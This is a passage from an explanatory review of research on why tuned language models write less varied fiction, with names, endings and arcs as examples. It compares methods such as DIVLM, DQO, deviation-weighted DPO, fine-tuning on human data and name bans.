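where *R* is the range of content learned in pretraining and $Q^{*}$ is the way of writing learned in post-training. To get this, they put a short note on the content before every pretraining document. The post-training examples carry such notes too, but that stage of training doesn't correct the model's predictions of them. When someone asks for a story, the model writes a note first and then a story to fit it.

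On the "Once upon a time" stories, this closed about 85% of the gap between an ordinary tuned model of 2.5 billion parameters and its base model. The researchers also report a better balance of diversity and quality than with standard SFT. The result supports the earlier evidence from Olmo that imitation alone can narrow a model's fiction, before any preference tuning. It doesn't show what happened to endings, because the score averages all eight attributes and only narrative structure comes close to measuring them. The method also requires pretraining a model again from scratch, and it restores the variety of the pretraining text, including any stereotypes in it.

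A base model may also be a bad target because some of its variety is bad writing. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts only outputs that pass a quality threshold. By that measure, preference-tuned models were more varied in meaning than base or SFT models, because more of their outputs passed. This is a good reason not to treat every loss of variety as damage. But the paper's tasks needed no human judges, and a quality threshold for fiction would be much harder to set. If it required a clear resolution, it would discard many of the open endings that human writers favour.

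### Rewarding the unusual

Preference tuning can also reward variety. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) modifies DPO and a related method to account for "deviation", a measure of how much a training story differs from the others for the same prompt. This helps the model learn from good stories that are rare. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, diversity rose by 23% while a quality score based on Reddit's reward system fell by 5%. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now," GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the modified model, a much smaller Llama, wrote about bear princes and a supernatural underwater world.

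The method did far worse when another team tried it. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, compared the method with their own system, DIVLM, and with DQO, from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. DQO rewards a group of answers for quality and for diversity, which it measures as the determinant of a matrix of the answers' similarities. For two stories with similarity *s*, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, which falls to zero when the stories are the same. All three methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Human evaluators scored sets of five stories from 1 to 5.

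| Source of the stories | Complete stories | Distance between stories | Quality, human score | Diversity, human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.6% | 0.125 | – | – |
| DQO | 98.3% | 0.135 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Chung and colleagues' method | 1.7% | 0.236 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| DIVLM | 98.5% | 0.226 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Human writers | – | 0.297 | – | – |

A rival team tested its own version of Chung and colleagues' method with its own data. That version produced the greatest distance between stories, but hardly any of the stories were complete. The version and data were the rival team's, so this doesn't refute the original result. It does show that a distance score can rise because the text is broken, for example when a story stops halfway and so has no ending at all, usual or otherwise.

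DIVLM first trains the base model further on passages from 150 books. The researchers then restore its ability to follow requests by adding 60% of the difference between the original tuned model's weights and the base model's. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the model writes ten stories for each prompt. A story that meets a minimum quality earns extra reward if the group is varied in genre, tone, style and names. Each story's reward also depends on the other nine, unlike in ordinary preference tuning.

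The 60% came from an experiment in which the stories became more reliable but less varied as the researchers added back more of the weight difference. So the same change in weights that makes this model follow requests also narrows its fiction. But that change combines all of the model's post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT. The extra reading mattered too. When the researchers applied the reinforcement learning directly to the original tuned model, its average diversity reward rose by only 18%, compared with 87% for the full method.

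DIVLM is the most successful of these methods at making stories vary without losing quality, but it wasn't designed to vary endings. Its closest target is tone, which can be humorous, somber or neutral. On average, a group of ten stories covered 60% of these tones before training and 83% after. Varying the tone doesn't necessarily vary the ending, since a somber story can still end with a widow at peace. Model stories already resolve more neatly than human ones, and DIVLM's quality reward may strengthen this tendency because it requires a clear beginning, development and resolution.

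DIVLM isn't designed for calibration either, since it rewards equal shares of nine genres and three tones rather than the shares found in human fiction. A third of the stories would have to be humorous, for example. A model that fully met this target could easily be more varied than any real group of writers.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* comes closest to testing plots. It examines how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and finds that both still collapse in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. It tentatively attributes this to the training exploiting and amplifying preferences implicit in the reward. If so, a method that makes stories more varied overall could still leave one favoured emotional arc in place, because the reward for that arc remains. The arc could persist because tuning instilled a value or because raters prefer familiar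 stories, and the abstract doesn't say which arc survived.

### Too little variety and too much

Some models vary about as much as people do, or more. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measured the ratio of a model's collision rate to that of the people it should match. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and anything higher is collapse. Four small tuned models answered questions from three large social surveys in the role of particular demographic groups. Three of them had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started close to 1. In a separate test that compared the structure of solutions to programming problems, the two Gemma models varied less than human programmers and the two Qwen models varied more.

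The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model came within 10% of the human collision rate on every survey. Smaller amounts of data could at first move a model further from the human rate. The model that had started near 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. Fine-tuning on human programs also moved all four models closer to 1, including both those that had started above it and those that had started below.

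A bound explains why enough data should work. If *p* is the human distribution, *q* the model's and *C* the collision rate, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

SFT reduces the divergence on the right, so a model that learns the human distribution well enough must also come close to its variety. Springer and colleagues found that more SFT examples made stories *less* varied, but both results follow if a model takes on the variety of whatever it imitates. Survey answers from thousands of people vary much more than a typical set of model answers for SFT.

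The study didn't test fiction, and it measured how well answers matched a population rather than how good they were. Its programming comparison included any program that Python could parse, whether or not it solved the problem. But its approach would suit endings because it doesn't set a fixed amount of variety. A developer could fine-tune a model on many human stories per prompt and count the endings before and after. If happy endings fell from 95% to near 55%, the model could have learned the human range all along. If they rose again after the next round of preference tuning, the preference data would be the likely cause.

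### What replaces a banned name

Forbidding a default outright seems simpler. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested this, among other remedies, by giving each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and telling it not to use them. The study had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and measured the chance that two characters drawn at random share a name. It counted matches on each model's known favourites separately from matches on names that became common only afterwards.

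| Method | Collisions on known favourites | Collisions on new names | Real names among English characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.0% | about 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The researchers call the rise in the middle column a balloon effect, because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another swell. After the ban, a Gemma model named 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3, which usually leaves its characters nameless, produced 78 Zorvaths and 73 Zephyrines. The ban still removed most of the repetition, cutting total collisions from 7.3% to 1.6%. The many odd new names were a bigger problem than the repetition that remained. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no measurable effect.

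The researchers' own method, speculative naming, has the model write a story with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. A program counts the names used so far, and the strict version rejects any that already belong to 2% of characters. Total collisions fell to 0.4%. Most of that reduction came from the blanks and the five proposals, which cut collisions by 89% without the counter. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens. Three readers who compared stories without knowing how each was written showed no reliable preference against the method, though they judged only a few dozen pairs. Human authors also reuse common names more often than the strict version allows.

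Changing the characters' names had little effect on the plots, and the similarity between stories barely changed. When the researchers dropped the five pictures that each story had to include, the stories grew more alike regardless of the names. The disappearance of the name Elara is therefore almost no evidence of whether the story still ends in a reconciliation.

The same kind of ban on an ending could help distinguish a value from mere concentration on the most likely endings. Suppose a model is forbidden to let an estranged father and daughter reconcile. If it switches to another stock ending that doesn't share the same moral, such as a sudden inheritance, it is probably just concentrating on whatever is most likely. If the daughter instead forgives her father at his grave, and in the next story forgives him in a letter she never sends, forgiveness has persisted despite the ban, which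 suggests a value.
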